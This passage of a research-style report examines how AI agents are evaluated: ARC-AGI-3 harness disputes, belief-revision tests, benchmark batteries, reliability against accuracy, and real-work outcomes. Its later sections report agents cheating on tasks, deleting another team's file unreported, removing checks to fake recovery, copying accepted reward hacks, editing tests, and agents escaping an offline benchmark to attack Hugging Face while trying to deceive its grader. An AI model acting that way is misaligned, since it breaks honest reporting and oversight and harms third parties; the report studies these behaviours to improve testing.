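| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize runs each test once, so differences of a point or two between the top scores mean little. The benchmark still separates weaker models clearly. Inkling 2 Small, tested in November, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on these games.

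A separate competition required programs that could run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56% and that the $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed. Tufa Labs had also won the preview, with a program that learned to predict which actions would change the screen.

### What the model remembers between moves

OpenAI started a dispute about these scores in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI asked why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% when it could finish much longer commercial games. It found that the official harness let the model see its past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

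OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the settings it uses in its own products. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about one-sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which, according to OpenAI, no leading model had got past the first. The main comparison changed both settings at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

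ARC Prize's runs with GPT-6 Astra provide stronger evidence, because they cover the unpublished games and six settings for how much the model reasons. Across those settings, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the provider adapter, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. Keeping the model's reasoning, as the adapter does, helped far more than additional reasoning did.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard harness, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at the low setting. Perhaps the model does more of its thinking in the visible reply when reasoning is off, and the harness carries that reply forward, whereas at the low setting more of the thinking goes into hidden reasoning that the harness discards. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

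Memory accounts for only part of the rise in scores over the year. OpenAI's best result on the unpublished games with the standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. The model itself must have become much better at inferring the rules, writing useful notes, or both.

### Whether to test the model or the system

ARC Prize had planned to publish official scores only for models without a harness, by which it mainly meant software people design specifically for these games.

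ARC Prize had good evidence for excluding such software. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses, showed them only three public games, and then tested the harnesses on others. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it. A high score on familiar games can therefore reflect the designer's skill more than the model's ability. To make the same point, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

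This is also a reason to be wary of some large reported improvements. NVIDIA (2026) states that its agent system took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but the first figure matches the model's official score on the unpublished games, while the second comes from the public ones. It is also unclear which set is harder, because the March paper describes the public games as easier and ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

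ARC Prize also wants to compare providers on equal terms. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI by defending a standard approach without provider-specific settings. In its paper, ARC Prize also argues that a truly general system should not need special software for each new task.

OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that its products give them this access. A harness that discards the reasoning tests a setup few customers use. The comparison with people supports OpenAI here, because a human player remembers why they made the last move. *Schema* (2026), which compares the basic harness with coding tools and its own system, likewise concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness.

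Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no strategy for the games, so the strongest objection to custom harnesses does not apply to the provider adapter. The adapter preserved conclusions that the model had reached itself, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The 37-point gap suggests that GPT-6 Astra could usually discover the rules but could not reliably keep what it needed in its own notes.

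The standard score remains useful, particularly to someone whose software keeps only visible notes. The ranking depends on which setup is used. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter, while Gemini 4 Argon loses 48 points without its provider's memory features. The adapter score is more relevant to a company that will use those features, but the preserved reasoning is hidden, so outsiders cannot check what the model carried forward.

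Since September, ARC Prize has reported both scores and labeled them separately. This settles the dispute better than choosing one harness would, but it leaves other choices open. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can show the game as an image, as numbers, as a summary of objects or as a list of changes. The harness can also prompt the model for one move or a whole sequence, and let it write code.

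ARC Prize tried that last option with GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code or take notes.

### What near-perfect scores establish

A leading model with its memory intact can now work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game of this kind and finish it with less trial and error than most people need. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score near 100% is well above typical human performance.

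ARC Prize found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the mechanics, although it had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent system that shows the same efficiency at a lower overall score. It completed 143 of the 183 public levels and scored 59.4%, but its median action count on completed levels was 0.77 times the human baseline. Systems like this lose most of their points on levels they never finish, so the score behaves much like a weighted completion rate.

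The games' unfamiliarity is harder to establish. ARC Prize keeps the test games private and designed them to differ from the public ones, but developers can train on similar games, as they could with the earlier puzzles. The paper gives evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think's training included those puzzles. The model used ARC's color code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

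*Schema* reported in September that models whose training data ended before ARC-AGI-3's release had scored at most 30% with the basic harness. Later models may have scored higher because they saw the public games during training, but they are also stronger in general, so the scores don't show which explanation is right.

ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, a definite end and no randomness, which makes them more predictable than most ordinary work. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027 that will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

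### Whether the agent changed its mind

Near-human efficiency on the hidden games rules out blind search as the main explanation for the best scores. But as Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, it does not show that a system revises its beliefs when the evidence contradicts them. A player can be efficient because it quickly corrects a wrong guess, or because its first guess was right. A model that recognizes a mechanic from its training may never have to revise a guess.

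Kim and Kim distinguish revision from repeated guessing. Two agents may fail at first and later find the same solution, one by working out why its plan failed and changing the faulty part, the other by producing new plans until one works. Both approaches are legitimate, but only the first shows that the agent used the evidence. The first agent may take fewer actions, but counting actions cannot show what either agent concluded from its failure.

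One proposed test branches from a single point in a game, such as r11l. In the first level of r11l, the player has to bring a purple object to a target by moving two connected endpoints, one white and one dark gray. Clicking a black cell moves the white endpoint there. Clicking the dark gray endpoint makes the two endpoints swap roles.

Suppose an agent believes that the white endpoint can move and the dark-gray one is fixed. The tester records this belief, saves the game and the agent's history, and continues from there in four ways.

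| What the agent sees next | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Clicking the dark-gray endpoint swaps the roles | Give up the belief that this endpoint is fixed |
| Clicking a black cell moves the white endpoint | Keep the belief that the white endpoint can move |
| Clicking a gray obstacle moves nothing | Keep both beliefs |
| No new evidence | Continue as before |

Comparing the branches is essential because an agent that changes its plan in all four may simply be unstable, and one that never changes it is ignoring the evidence. The agent should also revise only the belief that the evidence contradicts, and its next moves should reflect the change. Kim and Kim recommend giving every branch the same computing budget, so that extra attempts aren't mistaken for learning, and repeating the test to allow for random variation.

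They also propose a similar comparison between games. A tester could change ls20's colors and layouts but keep its rules, then keep its appearance but change what the shape-changing object does. An agent that had learned the rule should cope with the first change and adjust to the second.

Kim and Kim present the branching test as a worked example, without results for any model, so it is not yet evidence against GPT-6 Astra or its successors. One of the programs Astra wrote in the maze game checked its predictions against what happened, which suggests some attention to contrary evidence. Still, an agent can detect a mismatch without drawing the right conclusion from it.

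The test also depends on finding out what the agent believes. The agent may not use the belief it states, as with the rules that models stated for the grid puzzles, and asking for its belief may prompt it to think more carefully. The best systems may be the hardest to test because they form few wrong beliefs in games like these. A tester could plant a false rule in the agent's notes, but that would measure whether the agent corrects a belief someone else supplied.

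## Combining the tests, and whether they add to accuracy

A battery is a set of tests that each measure a different ability of the same system, here recovery, consistency, gain from practice and ability to learn new rules. The tester can publish the scores side by side as a profile or combine them into one total. A total makes it easier to rank systems and follow them over time, but someone has to decide how much each ability counts.

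The battery may also be unnecessary, if accuracy already predicts the other scores.

### A profile or a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports both. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores.

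The battery has ten parts, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Newer systems have overtaken both, but the scores still show how a total can hide uneven abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it.

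Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favor breadth. Because they add up the points, strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. A system with perfect scores on nine parts and no memory storage would get 90%, even though it would start each day with no memory of the day before. If they had multiplied the ten scores, GPT-5's total would be zero, because at least one of those scores is zero. The battery tests some learning from feedback, such as working out an unstated sorting rule, but it doesn't test recovery from errors or consistency across runs.

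Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, reasoning, attention and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of people the system outperformed in each faculty, without combining these results into a total. The researchers expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would be unable to do some things that most people can do.

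One of the framework's example profiles is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. That standard also combines the scores, because the weakest one determines whether the system passes. Few people would pass. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The real share would be higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

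The framework has not yet produced results for real systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public hackathon to build the missing tests. The framework treats variation between runs as noise that makes a score less certain, whereas Rabanser and colleagues treat it as something to measure. A DeepMind profile could therefore give a consistent agent and an erratic one the same score.

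### What the weights decide

Rabanser and colleagues do calculate a total for reliability, as the plain average of three scores. One is consistency, and another is robustness to new wording, new data formats and tool failures. The third is predictability, which reflects how well an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. After each task the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 1, and its predictability is

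1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)^2

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that reports a confidence of 0.9 and then fails scores only 0.19 on that task.

The researchers also measure safety but keep it out of the total, because an average could mask rare, serious failures. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for example, the model scored 0.804 for consistency, 0.695 for predictability and 0.922 for robustness, for a total of 0.81. An AI judge found that it broke a rule, such as the requirement to charge and refund the right amounts, on about 5% of tasks. The average severity of these violations was 0.625, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Multiplying frequency by severity gives a risk of about 0.03, so the safety score is 0.97. Including safety would have raised the model's total to 0.85, even though its violations were fairly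 serious.

Weights also determine which agent ranks first. In Princeton's table of 15 agents, a different agent leads on each of the three scores in the total. The most robust agent solves 50.3% of its tasks and ranks seventh overall. On GAIA alone, Princeton lists an agent with 25.7% accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 76.2%, yet both have an overall reliability of 0.82. A buyer who saw only the reliability totals would not know that the two differ in accuracy.

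### The case against a standard battery

*Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) called the search for a single test or a standard battery "futile". A general-purpose system has to handle tasks its designers did not foresee, and people will want such systems for countless purposes, so no fixed list of tests can suit them all. The paper also objected that most proposed tests measured a system at a single moment, although an adaptive system changes over time.

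They called instead for a theory of tasks and a theory of tests. A theory of tasks would describe each task and its environment by measurable properties, such as complexity, and define a distance between any two tasks. A tester could then use an agent's record on flight bookings to estimate how it would do on a similar task, such as hotel bookings, or a less similar one, such as insurance claims. Without such a theory, it is unclear how well scores on ten tasks predict performance on an eleventh.

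A defender can reply that a battery does not have to suit every purpose. Bieger and colleagues themselves list finding a system's strengths and weaknesses as a reason to evaluate it, and a fixed set of tests can find them for a specified kind of work. A battery can also come before a theory of tasks. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory grew out of the results of earlier tests, and a theory of tasks for AI may need similar results. Newer tests such as Continual Learning Bench also measure change over time, at least in short sequences.

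This is a good argument for building batteries, but a weaker argument for borrowing their structure from psychology. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes which abilities correlate in people. The correlations may differ in AI systems, and only data from those systems can show whether they do.

### One factor behind most benchmark scores

If every model that beat another at coding also beat it at mathematics and science, one number per model would be enough to rank them on all three. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) tested how close real benchmarks come to this using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

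The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model scores high on it by doing well on most of the tests. The second was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were better at office work and computer use than at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

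Epoch AI later compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It reports a median of 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A coding benchmark therefore predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics benchmark does. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI publishes a combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says draws on 41 benchmarks.

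These figures probably overstate how much the benchmarks have in common. Some pairs shared only five models. Some benchmarks included models released years apart, and a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. In the 2025 analysis, Epoch also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which could strengthen the common pattern.

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two from 2023, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and another that found a single factor. It attributes the disagreement partly to test collections that cover too few abilities.

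Epoch's analyses are similarly limited as evidence on whether a battery is needed. Most of the benchmarks measure accuracy on separate tasks, so the common factor shows that accuracy on one kind of task predicts accuracy on another, but not that accuracy predicts recovery, consistency or learning from practice.

A strong correlation would also not show what causes it. Epoch describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, however, a developer could raise a model's accuracy without improving its recovery, and accuracy would stop being a good guide to recovery. Epoch considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because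 Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The desktop study by Hu and colleagues gives more direct evidence, though from only one weak model. Training on error-free work made the model more accurate from a clean start but no better at recovering from errors.

### Reliability against accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy has improved much faster than reliability. Their February 2026 version covered 14 models. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other. Kahn gives the one-seventh figure for customer service, but probably swapped the two figures, since Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench, which tests customer service, and hardly any on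 GAIA. The final version, with 15 models, shows the same pattern. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Reliability lags behind accuracy, but comparing the two rates directly makes the gap look much larger than it is, because reliability started higher and had less room to rise. The least accurate of the 15 agents solves 16.7% of its tasks and has a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate solves 80.0% and has a reliability of 0.85. That is a difference of 63 points in accuracy and 16 in reliability. Compared with the least accurate agent, the most accurate falls short of a perfect score by 76% less in accuracy and 52% less in reliability.

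A lag also doesn't show that reliability needs a separate test. If reliability rose by exactly one point for every four points of accuracy, it would lag badly, but you could still predict it perfectly from accuracy. The table shows how closely Princeton's published scores for the 15 agents follow accuracy.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 | 0.77 to 0.97 |
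| Predictability | 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
| Consistency | 0.54 | 0.04 to 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.31 | −0.24 to 0.71 |

Accuracy predicts the overall score very well, partly because of the formula for predictability. An agent that always reports complete confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, and many of the older models were overconfident. Consistency and robustness are less closely tied to accuracy, so they are more likely to add information.

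The high overall correlation also depends on including old, weak models. Among the six most accurate agents, which solve between 66.5% and 80.0% of their tasks and have consistency scores from 0.72 to 0.84, the correlation drops to about 0.3. Most buyers choose among models like these, so the separate scores may be useful to them. But six agents are far too few to establish this, since the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.9.

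Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate tests would be redundant for a perfectly accurate agent, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In their article for AI as Normal Technology, they estimate that agents doing high-stakes work unsupervised would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years, but they doubt it because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

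### Whether models change places

A separate test is most clearly useful when it ranks models differently than accuracy does. Tests with repeated attempts sometimes do this. On business tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average accuracy but second in pass^20.

The evidence on recovery is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' desktop tests, the three models that recovered least often also seldom succeeded from a clean start. By contrast, GPT-5 did poorly from a clean start in Recovery-Bench but much better when it took over failed runs. SecondChance provides little evidence about how most models rank, because all but one fully recovered in 3% of runs or fewer without help. UndoBench's main recovery rates pool two models at a time, so they give no ranking.

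In Continual Learning Bench, systems rank differently on final performance than on gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad performed worse with its history than GPT-5.4 did with a notepad or with ACE, but its gain was more than twice that of either GPT-5.4 setup. Some of this difference could come from noise in the stateless scores.

### What would settle the question

All of these comparisons involve few models. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 between accuracy and recovery is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the two abilities could be almost unrelated or closely related. With 50 models, the range would narrow to between 0.39 and 0.75. Even that range is too narrow, because models from the same developer share data and methods and so provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

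Noisy tests can also make one ability look like two. Suppose two versions of an accuracy test correlate at 0.9, while two versions of a recovery test correlate at only 0.5. Even if the accuracy and recovery tests measured the same ability, we would expect their scores to correlate at only √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then suggest that accuracy and recovery are nearly the same ability. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the scores of more than 4,000 models on an existing leaderboard to separate real differences in capability from measurement noise. Researchers need to do the same with scores from tests of recovery and practice.

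A decisive study would use the same harness to give the whole battery to at least 50 models released within about a year of one another. It would include two tests of each ability to check, for example, whether scores on the two recovery tests correlate more strongly with each other than with accuracy. Few developers train leading models, so most of the 50 would have to be smaller open-weight ones, and the results might not hold for the best systems.

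The researchers would also need an outcome that matters in its own right, such as the cost of an agent's mistakes during a month of booking staff travel. They would fit one formula to predict this cost from accuracy alone and another to predict it from accuracy and the other scores, then compare the predictions for models they had not used to fit the formulas. Accuracy would be enough for that job if the extra scores did not improve the predictions. If they did, the researchers could drop one test at a time to see which ones were worth keeping.

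Even then, the result might hold only while developers kept working on the same mix of abilities. Researchers would have to train several models for accuracy alone to find out whether recovery, consistency and learning also improve as a result.

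## What these batteries still fail to show

Even if every test in a battery works as intended, the scores still come from simulated tasks that take hours rather than months, and from systems that may behave differently when nobody is grading them.

### Success in real work

Some of the most direct evidence about real work comes from companies that track their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers research tasks that the company's staff gave to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

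Success depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A single recovery or learning score per agent cannot predict this difference. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found a similar pattern. Maintainers accepted 92% of the documentation changes written by OpenAI's Codex, while most agents had lower acceptance rates for bug fixes and new features.

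OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If 40% of delegated tasks were monitoring and 60% were the harder coding work, overall success would be about 47%. Reversing those proportions would raise it to 57% without any change in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers also complained about agents' judgment. Success on tasks that a person has already chosen and defined is a poor measure of that judgment.

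Software repair allows a closer comparison because automated tests and experts can judge the same patch. METR had four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. For some models, the rejection rate was as high as two-thirds, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*.

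An agent that scored 60% on the benchmark would therefore produce acceptable patches for about 30% of the tasks. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because tests written for one fix can reject other valid ones, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better.

METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on ability, because the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as human contributors can. A good recovery score should help predict how well an agent makes those revisions. Suppose maintainers refuse half the patches from each of two agents. If one agent can fix 80% of its refused patches after reading the comments, 90% of its patches are eventually accepted. If the other can fix only 20%, its total is 60%. METR's study had no round of revision, so it cannot show whether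 recovery scores predict this difference.

Expert acceptance is an imperfect standard too. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 73.5% of agents' proposals to reorganize code, but many of the merged changes introduced problems that an automatic code checker could detect. Reviewers may also treat AI work more harshly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked people how willing they were to accept changes that had passed automated checks. For reorganized code, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version than a human's, and 21 were more willing. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), some maintainers refuse to review AI code on principle. Studies that use acceptance as their outcome should therefore hide from reviewers who wrote the code.

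A recovery or learning score may not predict success at work, even when the tasks are realistic. Asawa and colleagues had experts check that the tasks in Continual Learning Bench were realistic, but this does not show that an agent with a higher gain will do better in a job. SecondChance's recovery rates are not forecasts either, because, as Dokme and colleagues note, their collection does not show how often agents make errors. An office agent that made mostly simple mistakes might recover far more often than the 16% that GPT-6.1-sol managed without help.

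### Weeks and months

The sequences in Continual Learning Bench contain 12 to 120 problems. If the office's travel agent made 20 bookings a day, a sequence of 40 would cover two days of work, but the agent would make about 2,500 bookings in six months.

Short sequences miss rare situations. Suppose one booking in 200 is for a passenger whose passport shows a different name from the staff directory. A sequence of 40 bookings has about an 18% chance of including such a case. A test of learning needs at least two, one to learn from and one in which to apply the lesson, and the chance of a sequence including two or more is less than 2%. In six months of work, the agent would meet about a dozen such cases.

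Feedback is also slower in many jobs. In Continual Learning Bench, the agent sees its score after every problem. If an agent books an employee a ticket to the wrong Portland, the employee may not notice until the day of travel, three weeks and 300 bookings later. The agent then has to connect the complaint with its original decision.

Testers can simulate months of work in less time, and the computing need not be too expensive. Sonnet 4.6 with plain history cost $30.40 for 301 problems, so 2,500 would cost about $250 at the same rate, and more in practice because the history keeps growing. Eventually the history would no longer fit in the model's input, so the good results of plain history on short sequences are weak evidence of how it would do in the third month of a job. Writing thousands of related tasks, with rules that change as often as they do at work, is probably a bigger obstacle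 than the computing cost.

### Learning that changes the weights

An agent can also learn through further training, which changes the model's weights. The office might train its agent every night on that day's corrected bookings. Continual Learning Bench allows such systems, but Asawa and colleagues tested none. Researchers usually evaluate methods that change the weights by how well the model then predicts text, learns new facts or answers separate test questions. These measures do not directly show whether an agent improves as it works.

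Learning in the weights takes up no space in the model's input, so it might suit long jobs better than notes. But it is harder to inspect and undo. A tester can delete a note and see what difference it made, whereas a change to the weights can affect unrelated tasks. Training on flight bookings might make the agent worse at refunds or more willing to break company policy. The tester would need to keep a copy of the original weights for the stateless runs and repeat the rest of the battery after each round of training. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but they need the developer's cooperation for other models.

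Hu and colleagues improved an agent's recovery by changing its weights, but they trained it on repairs they already knew had worked. An agent that trained on its own daily work would need a way to tell good examples from bad. Otherwise it could learn to repeat mistakes that nobody had noticed.

### Errors that leave no record

SecondChance finds only errors that change stored data. If an agent wrongly tells an employee that a ticket is refundable, the booking database doesn't change, so the mistake would never enter the collection. Even if the employee then cancels the trip because of that advice, the cancellation looks like a valid request.

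Dokme and colleagues do check for false statements an agent makes after it resumes from an error. In tasks with a customer, a second language model reviews the conversation using a fixed rubric, and the researchers settle unclear cases. Testers could search the original attempts for wrong advice in the same way, but the judge would need access to the right answer. This is practical for refund rules, which the airline has written down, but much harder for a choice of research direction, where experts may disagree and results may take months.

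A tester could also insert a false statement into the agent's earlier messages and see whether the agent corrects it. As with other injected errors, this test leaves out the mistaken belief that would normally produce the statement. Correcting advice also requires telling the user about the mistake, which most models in SecondChance rarely did.

### Passing by cheating

A test shows what a system did, which depends on its inclinations as well as its abilities. An agent that could do a task honestly may still take a shortcut, and a grader that checks only the result may give it full marks.

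The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. A test that checked only the free space would have passed the agent, even though it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

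Small differences between models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, but the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Measured rates can also be too low. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search its test records for actions that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the language model may miss some cases.

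Agents can also take shortcuts on tests of recovery and practice. An agent can appear to recover from an error by deleting the check that exposed it. In a sequence of tasks, an agent can find the answer key during the first task, note its location, and score much higher on the rest. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task using information it would not have in a realistic setting.

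Cheating can also carry over from one task to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat that the grader had accepted. On a new problem with no record of earlier submissions, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. This is transfer in the ordinary sense, and a grader that counted only passed tests could score it as useful learning. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably discourage copying, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the example they saw.

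Testers can make cheating harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a check or tampering with the grading code. According to the abstract, simple protections reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The protections did not lower task success. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a low cheating rate on standard tasks may not hold on harder ones.

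Hidden tests may add little to the detection of cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where the agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally. This may be because a program written without cheating can also fail hidden tests if it has a bug, so a failure doesn't prove cheating.

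### Good news for users, a warning for risk assessors

In office work, an agent that loses its connection to a server and finds another route has recovered successfully. Someone assessing whether the agent could escape from a sealed test environment may consider the same behavior dangerous, because the blocked route could be a security control.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scoring program, according to Faisal. Working around obstacles and building on earlier discoveries would help an agent in many tests of recovery and practice, but here these abilities made the agents more dangerous.

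An agent that corrects most of its errors is far more likely to finish a long task. This applies equally to harmless tasks, such as moving a database, and harmful ones, such as breaking into a database.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) looks for hazards it calls "mis-evolution" in agents that expand their own memory and tools. A growing library of skills may be a sign of progress in a test of practice, but under this framework it is also something to monitor.

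Users and risk assessors also need different measurements. A user wants to know how reliably the agent works in a particular setup, while an assessor wants to know the most it could achieve with good software and repeated attempts. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of completing a cyberattack, and an attacker can try 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 64%, although the chance that all 20 succeed is almost zero. An assessor should therefore take this agent seriously, even though an airline would never use one so unreliable.

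For the same reason, a low score can be a useful warning to users even when it isn't good evidence to a risk assessor that the model is safe. In SecondChance, GPT-6.1-sol ran with low reasoning effort and recovered more often when it had a repair plan, which a human attacker might be able to supply. Likewise, an assessor should judge GPT-6 Astra by its near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with its provider's memory features rather than by its much lower score with the standard harness.

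AISI warns that more capable models could cause more harm even without cheating more often, because they may find methods that are more effective and harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests and scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so its rare cheating could do more harm than frequent cheating by a weaker model.

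### Training for the tests

Developers can train agents on any battery once its tasks are public, and some of this training is worthwhile. An agent that practices on thousands of damaged databases and can then repair one it has never seen has gained a useful skill. But its score becomes weaker evidence that it can recover from other kinds of error, just as a month of practicing sit-ups makes a sit-up count a worse measure of fitness.

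In a test of how much a system improves with practice, leaked answers can even make it look like a worse learner. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 on the database sequence with its history and 0.21 without. Suppose training had already taught the model the database's conventions, raising its score without history to 0.50 but leaving its score with history at 0.55. Its normalized gain would fall from about 43% to 10%.

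Keeping the test items secret stops developers from training on the answers, which is why Gray Swan keeps its items private. As with the grid puzzles, developers can still train on similar tasks that they write themselves. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the items to the provider's servers, so secrecy depends partly on the provider not training on them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults. OpenAI could identify the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them.

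Testers can also replace the items regularly. Continual Learning Bench, for example, could use new column names and price formats in each round. If a system did much worse on the new version than on an equally difficult old one, that would suggest it had learned specific details of the old version. To keep scores comparable over time, testers would have to run some of the same systems on both versions.

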